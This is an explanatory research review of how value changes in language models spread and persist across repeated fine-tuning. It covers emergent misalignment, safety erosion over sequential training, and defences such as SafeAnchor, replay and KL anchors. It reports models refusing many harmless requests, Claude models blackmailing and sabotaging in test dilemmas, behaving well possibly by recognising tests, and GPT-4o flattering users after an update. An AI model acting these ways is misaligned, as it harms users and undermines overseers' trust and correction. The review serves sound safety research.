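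The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in a separate set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it removes a warning sign and leaves most of the problem in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such dilemmas.

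Another of their results supports the idea that training shapes a character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test of research sabotage when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, apparently because the model had learned good behaviour partly as a trait of Claude.

Anthropic's later experience suggests that the problem persists. Lindsey, who leads work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update lists generalisation among the team's subjects of basic research.

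OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well in fictional scenarios. They trained a second on documents about AIs that chose badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training. The copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but the differences mostly disappeared in conversation and in tasks where the model acted on its own.

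Oddly, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better on one test of concern for human well-being than the copy trained on good ones. Both behaved better than the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

OpenAI's result complicates one of Anthropic's findings. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. To test the stories alone, they compared a model trained on them with one that wasn't. That comparison can't show whether the AIs' good behavior in the stories mattered, because stories about badly behaved AIs might also have helped. The evidence from the advice data is stronger, because removing the rewriting step changed the quality of the answers but not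 their topic.

The effects of targeted training can spread further. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to correct ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents tried many methods against several benchmarks at once, which would favour methods that don't depend on one test. And success on a new test of deception doesn't show whether the training changed unrelated values.

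### What decides how far a change reaches?

The two problems seem to contradict each other partly because researchers judge them by different standards. If 5% of a model's answers to harmless questions become harmful, researchers report emergent misalignment. But when direct training removed about a third of Claude's misbehaviour in the dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues called the effect minor. A safety repair has to work in nearly all situations, whereas an unwanted change matters even if it affects only a few.

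How far a change spreads also depends on the content of the examples. Thousands of pieces of harmful advice share a simple explanation, that the adviser doesn't care about the user, and it applies far beyond finance or medicine. An example in which Claude ignores an opportunity for blackmail is more ambiguous, because it fits both a model with good values and one that has learned to recognise this kind of test. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the dilemmas, so many of the examples may have taught it little. Adding the reasons for a choice makes it less plausible that the model is only recognising a test, which could be why it helped so much.

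Including reasons in the training data doesn't guarantee that a change will spread, however. OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, yet their effect faded. One difference is that they described fictional AIs in the third person, whereas Anthropic's advice data had Claude do the reasoning. Variety may matter as well. Kutasov and colleagues found that behaviour in the dilemmas improved somewhat faster when they added descriptions of unused tools and more varied instructions to safety training.

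How far a change spreads also depends on the method used to make it. A ROME edit is tied to a key computed from particular words, so it may not carry over to a paraphrase. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to whatever its examples have in common, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, carried CounterMoral's judgements over to rewordings much better than ROME did. Because fine-tuning acts on these shared features, it is also more likely to affect judgements the developer wanted to keep.

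A developer who wants to change one judgement therefore needs different data from one who wants a generally more honest model. To change one judgement, the training data should probably include similar cases where the old verdict still holds, since otherwise nothing discourages the change from spreading. The developer could also add a KL penalty, which keeps the model's outputs close to the original's. For general honesty, varied situations and explicit reasons seem more useful. Either developer would have to test the model on cases very different from the training examples, by reading its answers or by measuring shifts along directions in its activations that correspond to traits.

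### From one change to several

Even if each change to a model's values spreads only modestly, the effects could matter as changes accumulate, especially if several push the same answers in the same direction. But later changes could also undo earlier drift.

Rao and colleagues describe repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment as largely unexplored. They tested three rounds, training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again, and also ran the opposite order. The results at first suggested that good values were easy to restore and hard to remove. About 40 examples of good advice realigned the model, and it stayed aligned when they tried to misalign it a second time.

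But the good answers in Rao and colleagues' data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice did misalign the model again, and the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared. The seemingly lasting change in values was mostly a side effect of answer length. Their experiment covers one model and three rounds, whereas factual editing runs reach thousands of edits. None of these value experiments approaches the dozens of separate revisions a developer might make over a model's lifetime.

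## Do earlier values survive later rounds of training?

The longest record of how later training affects earlier values comes from safety training. Researchers have taken models that already refuse harmful requests, put them through up to five more rounds of training on subjects such as medicine and coding, and measured how much of the earlier behaviour remained. Others have trained a model on six sets of human preferences in turn. Safety usually weakens unless the developer protects it, and protecting it has drawbacks. None of these longer experiments deliberately reversed an earlier value, as a real revision might.

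### What each round does to safety

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, used LoRA to train Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects, with 5,000 examples for each. After every round they gave the model a safety score out of 100, the average of three tests: how many harmful requests it refused (HarmBench), how truthful its answers were (TruthfulQA) and how free they were of social bias (BBQ).

| Training | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
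|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The starting score is hard to reconcile with other measurements. It is an average of three percentages, so to reach 91.4, even a model that refused every harmful request and showed no bias would need 74.2% on TruthfulQA. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the chat model with 34 billion weights gave truthful answers 70% of the time, and Guo and colleagues used the version with 7 billion. Researchers score TruthfulQA in more than one way, so the two figures may not be comparable, but a much smaller model would be unlikely to do better.

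Guo and colleagues' second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, raises the same doubt. They give it a starting score of 88.7, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) found in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* that version 0.2 of this model carried out 52.1% of HarmBench's harmful requests before any further training. It therefore refused at most 47.9% of them, so its average score could be at most 82.6, even with perfect truthfulness and no bias. The two groups used different models to judge the answers, and perhaps different versions of Mistral, which might explain some of the gap.

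Refusals also make up only a third of the score, so losing all of them would lower it by about 33 points. Llama-2 lost 48 points in three rounds, so its truthfulness or its bias must have become much worse as well. Yet its score on MMLU, the exam-style test, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. The downward trend is believable, but the size of each drop is not a reliable measure of how much damage a round of training does.

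Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide an independent check. They trained two models on three tasks (writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions) in all six orders. After each round, they measured safety by *attack success*, the percentage of 240 harmful requests that the model carried out.

| Order of training | Llama-3-8B (5.8% at start) | Mistral-7B (52.1% at start) |
|---|---|---|
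| Code, summaries, science | 30.4 → 30.4 → 43.3 | 59.2 → 72.5 → 76.2 |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4 → 34.6 → 33.8 | 59.2 → 75.0 → 73.8 |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7 → 30.4 → 52.1 | 68.3 → 66.2 → 74.6 |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7 → 38.8 → 24.6 | 68.3 → 75.8 → 67.1 |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4 → 22.1 → 19.6 | 65.4 → 72.9 → 57.9 |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4 → 22.1 → 27.9 | 65.4 → 62.5 → 62.5 |

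Both models ended less safe than they began in every order, but the losses didn't build up steadily. On average, the first round accounted for 63% of the total rise in attack success for Llama and 73% for Mistral. It stayed the same or fell in 10 of the 24 later rounds. Order also mattered a great deal. Science questions raised Llama's attack success to only 10.4% when they came first, but the two sequences that ended with them finished at 47.7% on average. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, report larger losses in the second and third rounds than in the first, and almost the same final score in all six orders of their first three subjects.

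The damage also occurs when every round covers the same subject. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models on three rounds of code alone, attack success rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. Gemma-2-9B held up better, with attack success rising from 2.1% to an average of 8.5% over the six mixed sequences.

Some of the caution Llama lost was excessive. Before the extra training, it refused 72% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Afterwards, it refused 12% on average. The training made it less likely to refuse requests in general, and a developer might welcome part of that change.

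### Why aligned behaviour may revert

One explanation is that a model tends to return to what it learned in its original training on internet text. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this *elasticity*. They distinguish *resistance*, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour during alignment, from *rebound*, its tendency to return to that behaviour when it is later trained in the opposite direction. They report that more deeply aligned models rebound faster.

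Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since the better a model predicts a text, the less information is needed to store it. Each set of training data has a pull on the model that grows with the size of the set and with the distance between the model and the data:

pull ∝ (size of dataset) × (change in KL divergence from its distribution)

If a model learned from 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text and 100 million tokens of alignment data, the ordinary text would influence the model 100,000 times as strongly for the same change in divergence. Further training that disturbs the model would then weaken its alignment first.

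Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) summarise the experimental support in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. Undoing alignment gave a lower training loss than instilling it. When Ji and colleagues trained models on bad examples, those that had seen more examples of good behaviour started out better but deteriorated faster. Larger models also declined faster at first.

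But the pull is only a metaphor. Later training doesn't use the original text, so nothing in the new objective draws the model back to it. The rebound experiments also used data that opposes alignment, while medical or coding examples don't oppose it. And a steady pull towards the original model would not predict the partial recovery in safety that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw in later rounds.

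Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, instead treat the loss of refusals as ordinary forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on mathematics problems, sentiment labels or code. Attacks succeeded more often after this harmless training, and more often still when the researchers added harmful examples. On this view, refusals fade like any skill that the new data doesn't exercise, so further training on refusals should help.

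### Which training examples do the damage?

Bach and colleagues asked whether some harmless examples erode safety more than others. For each of 15,000 general instructions, they computed the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the example affects the weights in training. They then trained copies of two models on different selections of 3,000 examples.

| Examples used | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
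|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients also left the models closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity would predict. But these examples were harmless. Many asked the model to classify something or answer a question from a given text, and their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples near the median. An aligned model usually writes at length, so training it to give a one-word answer requires a big change. Answer length had also distorted Rao and colleagues' results on good and bad advice.

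Bach and colleagues next trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn, using only the fifth of each batch whose gradients were nearest the median. This selection lowered attack success, averaged over the rounds, from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3-4B. Selecting examples at random gave 31.1% on Qwen2.5-7B, so training on less data explains little of the drop. Capping the size of each step gave 31.2%, and a KL penalty gave 33.5%. Selecting by gradient increased training time by about 50%. Because the results are averages, they don't show whether the damage kept growing from round to round.

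The method suits a developer who wants to add skills to a model without changing its values, but it would probably interfere with a value edit. An example that trains the model to change its verdict conflicts with what the model would otherwise say, so it is likely to have a large gradient. The filter would therefore tend to discard the examples needed for the edit.

### Keeping new training away from safety

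SafeAnchor restricts how the weights can change, without altering the training data. Guo and colleagues start with 500 examples of safe behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example they compute a gradient s, which measures how a small change to each LoRA weight would alter the probability of the safe answer. They average ssᵀ over the examples to get the *Fisher information matrix*, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which small weight changes affect safe answers most. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of the total effect.

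When the model trains on a new subject, the method removes most of each step that lies along those directions. If V holds the safety directions as columns and g is the gradient for the new subject, the adjusted gradient is

g − (1 − α)VVᵀg

With α = 0, the step avoids the safety directions completely, much as AlphaEdit's updates avoid the directions used for stored facts. Layers that matter less for safety get a larger α so the model can still learn. After each round, Guo and colleagues recompute the safety directions and merge them with the old ones, because training has changed the model.

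They add two further protections. The first is a KL penalty that discourages the model from changing its responses to the safety examples. The penalty compares the model with its version from the end of the previous round, so a small loss in one round becomes part of the baseline for the next. The second is a test on 200 other harmful requests after each round. If refusals have fallen by more than 5% of their original rate, they retrain the model for 200 steps on a mixture of safety examples and the current subject. They retrained three times over five runs of three rounds each.

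The table shows what each part added after training on medicine, law and code. The last column is the average score on tests of those subjects.

| Configuration | Safety | Subject tests |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Safety directions blocked completely | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Safety directions blocked adaptively | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| With KL penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| With KL penalty and monitoring | 85.2 | 61.4 |

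Blocking the safety directions accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The KL penalty added 1.3 points and monitoring added 1.5. Keeping the directions up to date mattered more than either, since the full method scored only 80.1 without that step.

Guo and colleagues compared SafeAnchor with seven alternatives over the same three rounds, including ordinary LoRA with no protection.

| Method | How it works | Safety | Subject tests |
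|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | No protection | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | Trains each round in directions perpendicular to earlier rounds | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Vaccine | Makes the model more resistant before the first round | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| Safe LoRA | Projects each finished update onto safety-related directions | 61.3 | 57.8 |
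| Safety examples | Adds 10% safety data to every round | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | Removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with safety | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | Combines projection, a KL penalty and monitoring | 85.2 | 61.4 |

The doubts about the safety score apply to every row, so the ranking may be more reliable than the scores themselves. It doesn't hold in every experiment, though: O-LoRA ranks near the bottom here, but Bach and colleagues found it the best of the alternatives to their method, with an average attack success of 16.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested Safe LoRA, applying it to updates they had already trained. It cut Llama's average attack success from 38.3% to 20.3%, but at the same setting it left Mistral slightly less safe than it was with no protection.

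### Reminding the model of its safety training

*Replay* mixes examples from earlier training into each new round. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 examples to every set of 5,000 task examples. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. In one version, the model trained directly on the written answers. In the other, called *distillation*, it trained to reproduce the scores that the original model gave to each possible next token. The table gives averages over three task orders.

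| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

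Training on the written answers made Mistral refuse almost every harmful request, but also two-thirds of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama already refused so many of these harmless requests that its refusal rate could hardly rise, but on XSTest, an easier set of harmless requests, the rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. Distillation kept both models near where they started, so Mistral remained willing to help with harmful requests.

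Task scores were similar under every method, so they did not reveal any of this. Changing the mixture helped somewhat. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and both kinds of training, Mistral's refusal rate on the harmless requests fell by 11–15 points, while its attack success rate rose by 1–6 points.

Guo and colleagues mixed in safety data at roughly the same rate, and their model's score still fell 27 points in three rounds. One likely reason is that the score includes truthfulness and bias, which examples of refusal wouldn't protect. The choice of examples could also matter, since Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used only requests that the original model had already handled correctly.

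### Six sets of preferences in turn

In the experiments so far, models were trained for safety and then on unrelated tasks. Repeated value revision would be more like several rounds of preference training. CPPO (2024), an early attempt at this, adapted PPO to balance new preferences against old ones and tested it on two halves of a single summarisation dataset. COPR (2025) used the best policies from earlier rounds to regularise each new policy, and tested this on three datasets.

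In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the sequence to six tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to follow instructions, match human experts' answers, be harmless, be helpful, respond safely and answer truthfully, in that order. Each round began with supervised training on good answers, followed by preference training based on DPO.

DPO works on a margin r, which grows as the model comes to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to a reference model. The function σ(r) converts the margin to a number between 0 and 1, and DPO's loss is −ln σ(r). Li and colleagues multiply it by an extra factor to produce a *focal loss*:

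L = −(1 − σ(r))² ln σ(r)

The factor is 0.25 when the model is evenly split on a pair (σ(r) = 0.5) and 0.01 when it has learned the pair well (σ(r) = 0.9). Training therefore concentrates on pairs the model hasn't learned or has begun to forget. Li and colleagues describe the factor as close to 1 for such pairs, but it is already well below 1 when the model is evenly split.

They combine this loss with replay. After each task, they add 20% of its data to a fixed-size buffer, dropping the oldest examples when full, and mix the buffer into the next task's data.

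After each round, they also adjust the weight change it produced. They discard its weakest components, keeping 90% of its squared size, and compare the rest with the changes from earlier rounds. They keep the part that points in new directions and halve the part that lies along old ones. For example, if an earlier round changed two weights by (1, 0) and a new round changes them by (4, 3), the model receives (2, 3).

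DeepSeek-V3 scored the final model's answers against reference answers. The last column shows how much scores on the first five tasks changed, on average, from the end of each task's own round to the end of the sequence.

| Method | Final score | Change in earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| L2P (learns prompts for the tasks) | 34.0% | +3.3 |
| No protection | 39.7% | −9.2 |
| CPPO | 46.1% | −10.2 |
| EWC | 46.2% | −11.8 |
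| O-LoRA | 48.7% | −18.3 |
| Replay | 49.1% | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4% | +1.3 |
| All six tasks trained together | 57.0% | not applicable |

LifeAlign matched a model trained on everything at once, and its scores on earlier tasks improved slightly. The weight adjustment mattered most. With replay alone, scores on earlier tasks fell by about 7 points. Adding the focal loss reduced the drop to 4.5 points, and adding the weight adjustment instead nearly eliminated it. LifeAlign also kept its lead on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, although scores on earlier tasks fell by 1.7 points on Mistral.

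The last column can be misleading. L2P had the best retention but the worst final score, because it learned little and so had little to forget. The averages also hide differences between tasks. On harmlessness, a model trained only on that task scored 45.8%, below both EWC (61.8%) and LifeAlign (54.4%), so the score is probably measuring more than harmlessness.

### When a new value contradicts an old one

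LifeAlign's retention score, like the forgetting formula from Chen and colleagues, counts a deliberate reversal as a loss. If a sixth round of training reversed one of five earlier values, cutting its score from 90% to 10% and leaving the other four unchanged, the average change would be −16 points. A model that the sixth round failed to change would get a perfect 0.

The protections can also resist such a revision. LifeAlign halves any change along an old direction, whether it reinforces the earlier change or opposes it. If one round moved a weight by +1 and a later round needs −1 to undo it, LifeAlign applies only −0.5, so half of the old change remains. Replay would keep training the model on the old verdict until someone deleted those examples from the buffer. SafeAnchor would resist a deliberate change to a refusal policy, because that change has to move the weights in directions SafeAnchor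 blocks. Nobody has tested these effects, but they follow from how each method works.

Chen and colleagues write that choosing between conflicting norms means deciding how much weight to give recent preferences against older ones, whether safety rules override local preferences, and whether different cultures or subjects need different values. They found no benchmark designed for later rounds of alignment that includes conflicting norms. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay results show a version of the problem even without a change of policy, since training Mistral to refuse harmful requests made it much less helpful with harmless ones.

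### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case in a deployed product is the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

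In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that this made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its fuller account, OpenAI blamed the way the update's changes combined.

Suppose the main training signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than an honest one, and each of three new signals scores it 0.4 points higher. With any one of them added, the flattering answer is still 0.6 points behind, so the model learns to avoid it. With all three, it is 0.2 points ahead, and the model learns to flatter. Testing each new signal separately would not reveal the problem.

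OpenAI tested the combined update, but none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the other results.

GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, according to another post by Willison. It is a rare public example of a model being revised repeatedly, but the updates may not have built on one another's weights. OpenAI describes its training process as starting from a pretrained base model, so each update may have been a new run with revised training methods. If so, values can drift between versions even when no version inherits damage from the previous one's weights. Returning to an earlier version also removed whatever the update had improved.

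## Does a penalty for moving away from the original model prevent drift?

Most preference training can include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, or anchor, to limit drift. How well this works over many rounds depends mainly on whether the anchor stays fixed or is updated along with the model. The experiments below cover preference training, narrow harmful training and skills such as mathematics, but none revised a model's moral judgements many times in a row.

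### What the penalty limits

When a reward model scores the answers, the language model trains to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β D(π‖π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the anchor, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In practice, the reward usually arrives at the end of an answer, while the penalty applies to every token. The penalty for each token is β times its log-probability under the model minus its log-probability under the anchor, with the subtraction done first.

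For any prompt, the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β)

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another and β is 0.5, training to completion multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by e², or about 7.4. The penalty also limits the model's total distance from the anchor, because moving away is worthwhile only if the gain in reward exceeds β times the divergence. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best model can't be more than 10 nats from the anchor.

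The penalty is much larger for adding new behaviour than for losing existing behaviour. If the original model calls an act acceptable in 5% of its answers and wrong in the rest, the penalty for dropping the minority verdict entirely is only ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats. If the original model gave some verdict once in a million answers and training raises that to 5%, the penalty is about 0.49 nats. A model can therefore lose its uncertainty about a contested question with very little penalty.

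### What a trust region limits

TRPO (trust region policy optimization), the predecessor of PPO, limits each update rather than the total distance from an anchor. It looks for the update that most improves the expected reward while keeping

average D(π_old‖π_new) ≤ δ

where π_old is the model just before the update and δ is a small limit.

PPO uses a rule that takes less computation. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to change the probability further once their ratio leaves a set range. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a range of 0.8 to 1.28. If the old model gave a good token a probability of 1%, raising it above 1.28% doesn't improve the training objective any further. But the next update starts from the new probability, so ten updates could raise it to about 12%. Even a single update can overshoot the range, so the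 rule isn't a strict limit.

A trust region therefore keeps each update small without limiting how far the updates move the model in total. Training can also penalize distance from a separate anchor model. The usual formula for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores several answers to the same prompt against one another, includes both.

### Fifty small steps

A simple model shows how much the choice of anchor matters. Represent the language model by a Gaussian distribution whose variance is 1 in every direction, and let each round of training shift its mean. The KL divergence between two such distributions whose means are a distance d apart is

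D = d²/2

A round with a divergence of 0.01 nats shifts the mean by √0.02, or about 0.14. The table shows the divergence from the starting point, in nats, after several rounds of this size.

| Rounds | All in one direction | All in perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.5 |

If every round moves the mean in the same direction, the distances add, so the divergence from the original model grows with the square of the number of rounds. It grows only in proportion to the number of rounds if each move is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because then the squared distances add. After 50 rounds in the same direction, the mean is about seven standard deviations from where it started, and the original and final distributions barely overlap. A developer who compared each model only with the previous one would still measure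 a divergence of 0.01 nats every round.

If the developer limits total divergence from the original model to 0.5 nats, the model can go through 50 rounds in unrelated directions but only seven in the same direction. The limit blocks the eighth even if the developer wants it. A developer who makes a model slightly more cautious in every revision would reach the limit quickly, and the divergence alone wouldn't show whether the developer intended the accumulated caution.

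### How a fixed anchor can undo earlier revisions

The formula for the best trade-off shows the same difference. If a developer repeats a completed round of training with the same rewards and anchor, the model should not change further. But the odds multiply by 7.4 each round if the anchor moves to the current model after every round. After three rounds they have grown about 400-fold, the same as after one round with a third of the penalty.

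A fixed anchor can also undo earlier edits when the rewards change, because the penalty still compares the model with the original. Suppose one round trains a model to be franker about medical risks, and the next rewards only shorter answers. In the second round, returning to the original's less frank answers lowers the penalty without reducing the reward, so long enough training would remove the frankness. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep rewarding frankness or choose an anchor that already has it, such as the previous round's model, which SafeAnchor uses.

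### What happens when the anchor moves?

Researchers have mostly changed the reference model to improve performance. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that relying on a fixed reference can limit how well DPO performs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similar problem in long reinforcement-learning runs on reasoning tasks. As training went on, the KL penalty increasingly dominated the loss, and the updates shrank. The researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser, which allowed the model to keep improving.

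The most detailed study of resets is *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024). It adapts DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. These methods have no separate KL penalty, but each compares the model with a reference, which serves as the anchor. A "hard" update copies the current model into the reference every τ steps. A "soft" update moves the reference's weights part of the way after every step:

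new reference = α × current model + (1 − α) × old reference

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate was 18.2% after ordinary DPO, 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. The gains were smaller for a version that had already gone through instruction training, which rose from 40.3% with ordinary DPO to 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard updates.

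Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then scored its answers to 150 provocative prompts on these and other qualities. Ordinary and moving-anchor training gave similar scores when the model was still close to the starting model. Further from it, ordinary training began to make the answers worse, while moving-anchor training continued to improve them. Two models with the same KL divergence from the starting model could therefore differ greatly in quality.

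How often the model was reset mattered a lot. Pythia's training took about 1,250 steps, so resetting every 512 steps meant two resets, and resetting every 64 meant 19. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model with resets to the one trained by the ordinary method. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Method | Steps between resets | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 512 | 41.8% | 34.2% |
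| DPO | 64 | 29.6% | 51.0% |
| KTO | 512 | 40.4% | 33.6% |
| KTO | 64 | 2.6% | 88.0% |

Soft updates with α = 0.9, or resets fewer than 16 steps apart, made training unstable. But resetting every 32 steps worked well for Llama-3, so no single interval suits every model and dataset.

Resets loosened the constraint, roughly as the trade-off formula predicts. To compare models at equal KL divergence, Gorbatovski and colleagues had to set β at 0.03 with a moving anchor and 0.01 with a fixed one. Two resets divide training into three stages, and three complete stages at 0.03 would have the same best result as one at 0.01. The close match may be partly luck, since the stages were not equally long and probably didn't run to completion.

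Looser limits explain only part of the benefit of resetting the anchor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the anchor with keeping it fixed and weakening the penalty to β/i in stage i. In theory both methods lead to the same result, but resets performed better. The paper attributes this to the moving anchor keeping the model near the region where the reward model worked well in the previous stage, which a weaker penalty doesn't do.

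Resetting the reference can also remove the protection altogether. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of image generators, updating the reference every 32 steps could leave a model unable to produce plausible pictures. The researchers suspect that once the reference had deteriorated, it could no longer correct the model. They therefore limited how far the reference could move from the initial model. The reference can then follow the model for a while, but only up to that fixed limit. In the Gaussian example, a limit of 0.5 nats would stop the reference after seven rounds in one direction.

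None of these experiments put a model through successive value revisions. The Pythia and Llama-3 results each come from one round of preference training on one dataset, with resets during the round. They show that occasional resets can improve training, but not that earlier values would survive 50 successive revisions.

### How well does a fixed anchor stop unwanted spread?

There is better evidence about values from a single round with a fixed anchor. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could prevent emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, using 5,400 examples of each. They then compared these defences:

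- **KL penalty:** penalises differences between the model's token probabilities and the original's.
- **LDIFS:** penalises changes in the model's internal activations.
- **Persona vector:** adds a direction associated with "evil" answers to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way.
- **Inoculation prompting:** tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant.
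- **Interleaving:** mixes in 5% ordinary, helpful examples.
- **Interleaving++:** chooses helpful examples that misaligned models predict much worse than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

The table averages the published results for the smaller model over the four datasets. "Harmful in subject" means harmful answers in the area the model was trained on. A company might want to prevent those too, but Kaczér and colleagues were looking for a defence that would still let customers teach a model something specific.

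| Defence | Misaligned on unrelated questions | Incoherent on unrelated questions | Harmful in subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

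The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the misalignment on unrelated questions for both model sizes, and it kept the smaller model's answers more coherent than any other defence did. But it also removed nearly half of the narrow change. Interleaving++ prevented about as much of the misalignment on unrelated questions without that loss, and Kaczér and colleagues judged it the best method overall.

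Changing the strength of the penalty didn't solve the problem.

| Penalty weight | Misaligned on unrelated questions | Harmful in subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

A penalty weight of 0.03 preserved nearly all of the narrow change but prevented less than half of the spread. A weight of 0.3 eliminated almost all the spread, but also most of the narrow change. None of these weights kept the change strong on its own subject without letting it spread, which is what a developer editing a value would want. Most of the scores come from single runs, so small differences mean little. Rao and colleagues warn that minor features of the training data can strongly affect emergent misalignment, so the size of the reduction may differ on other data.

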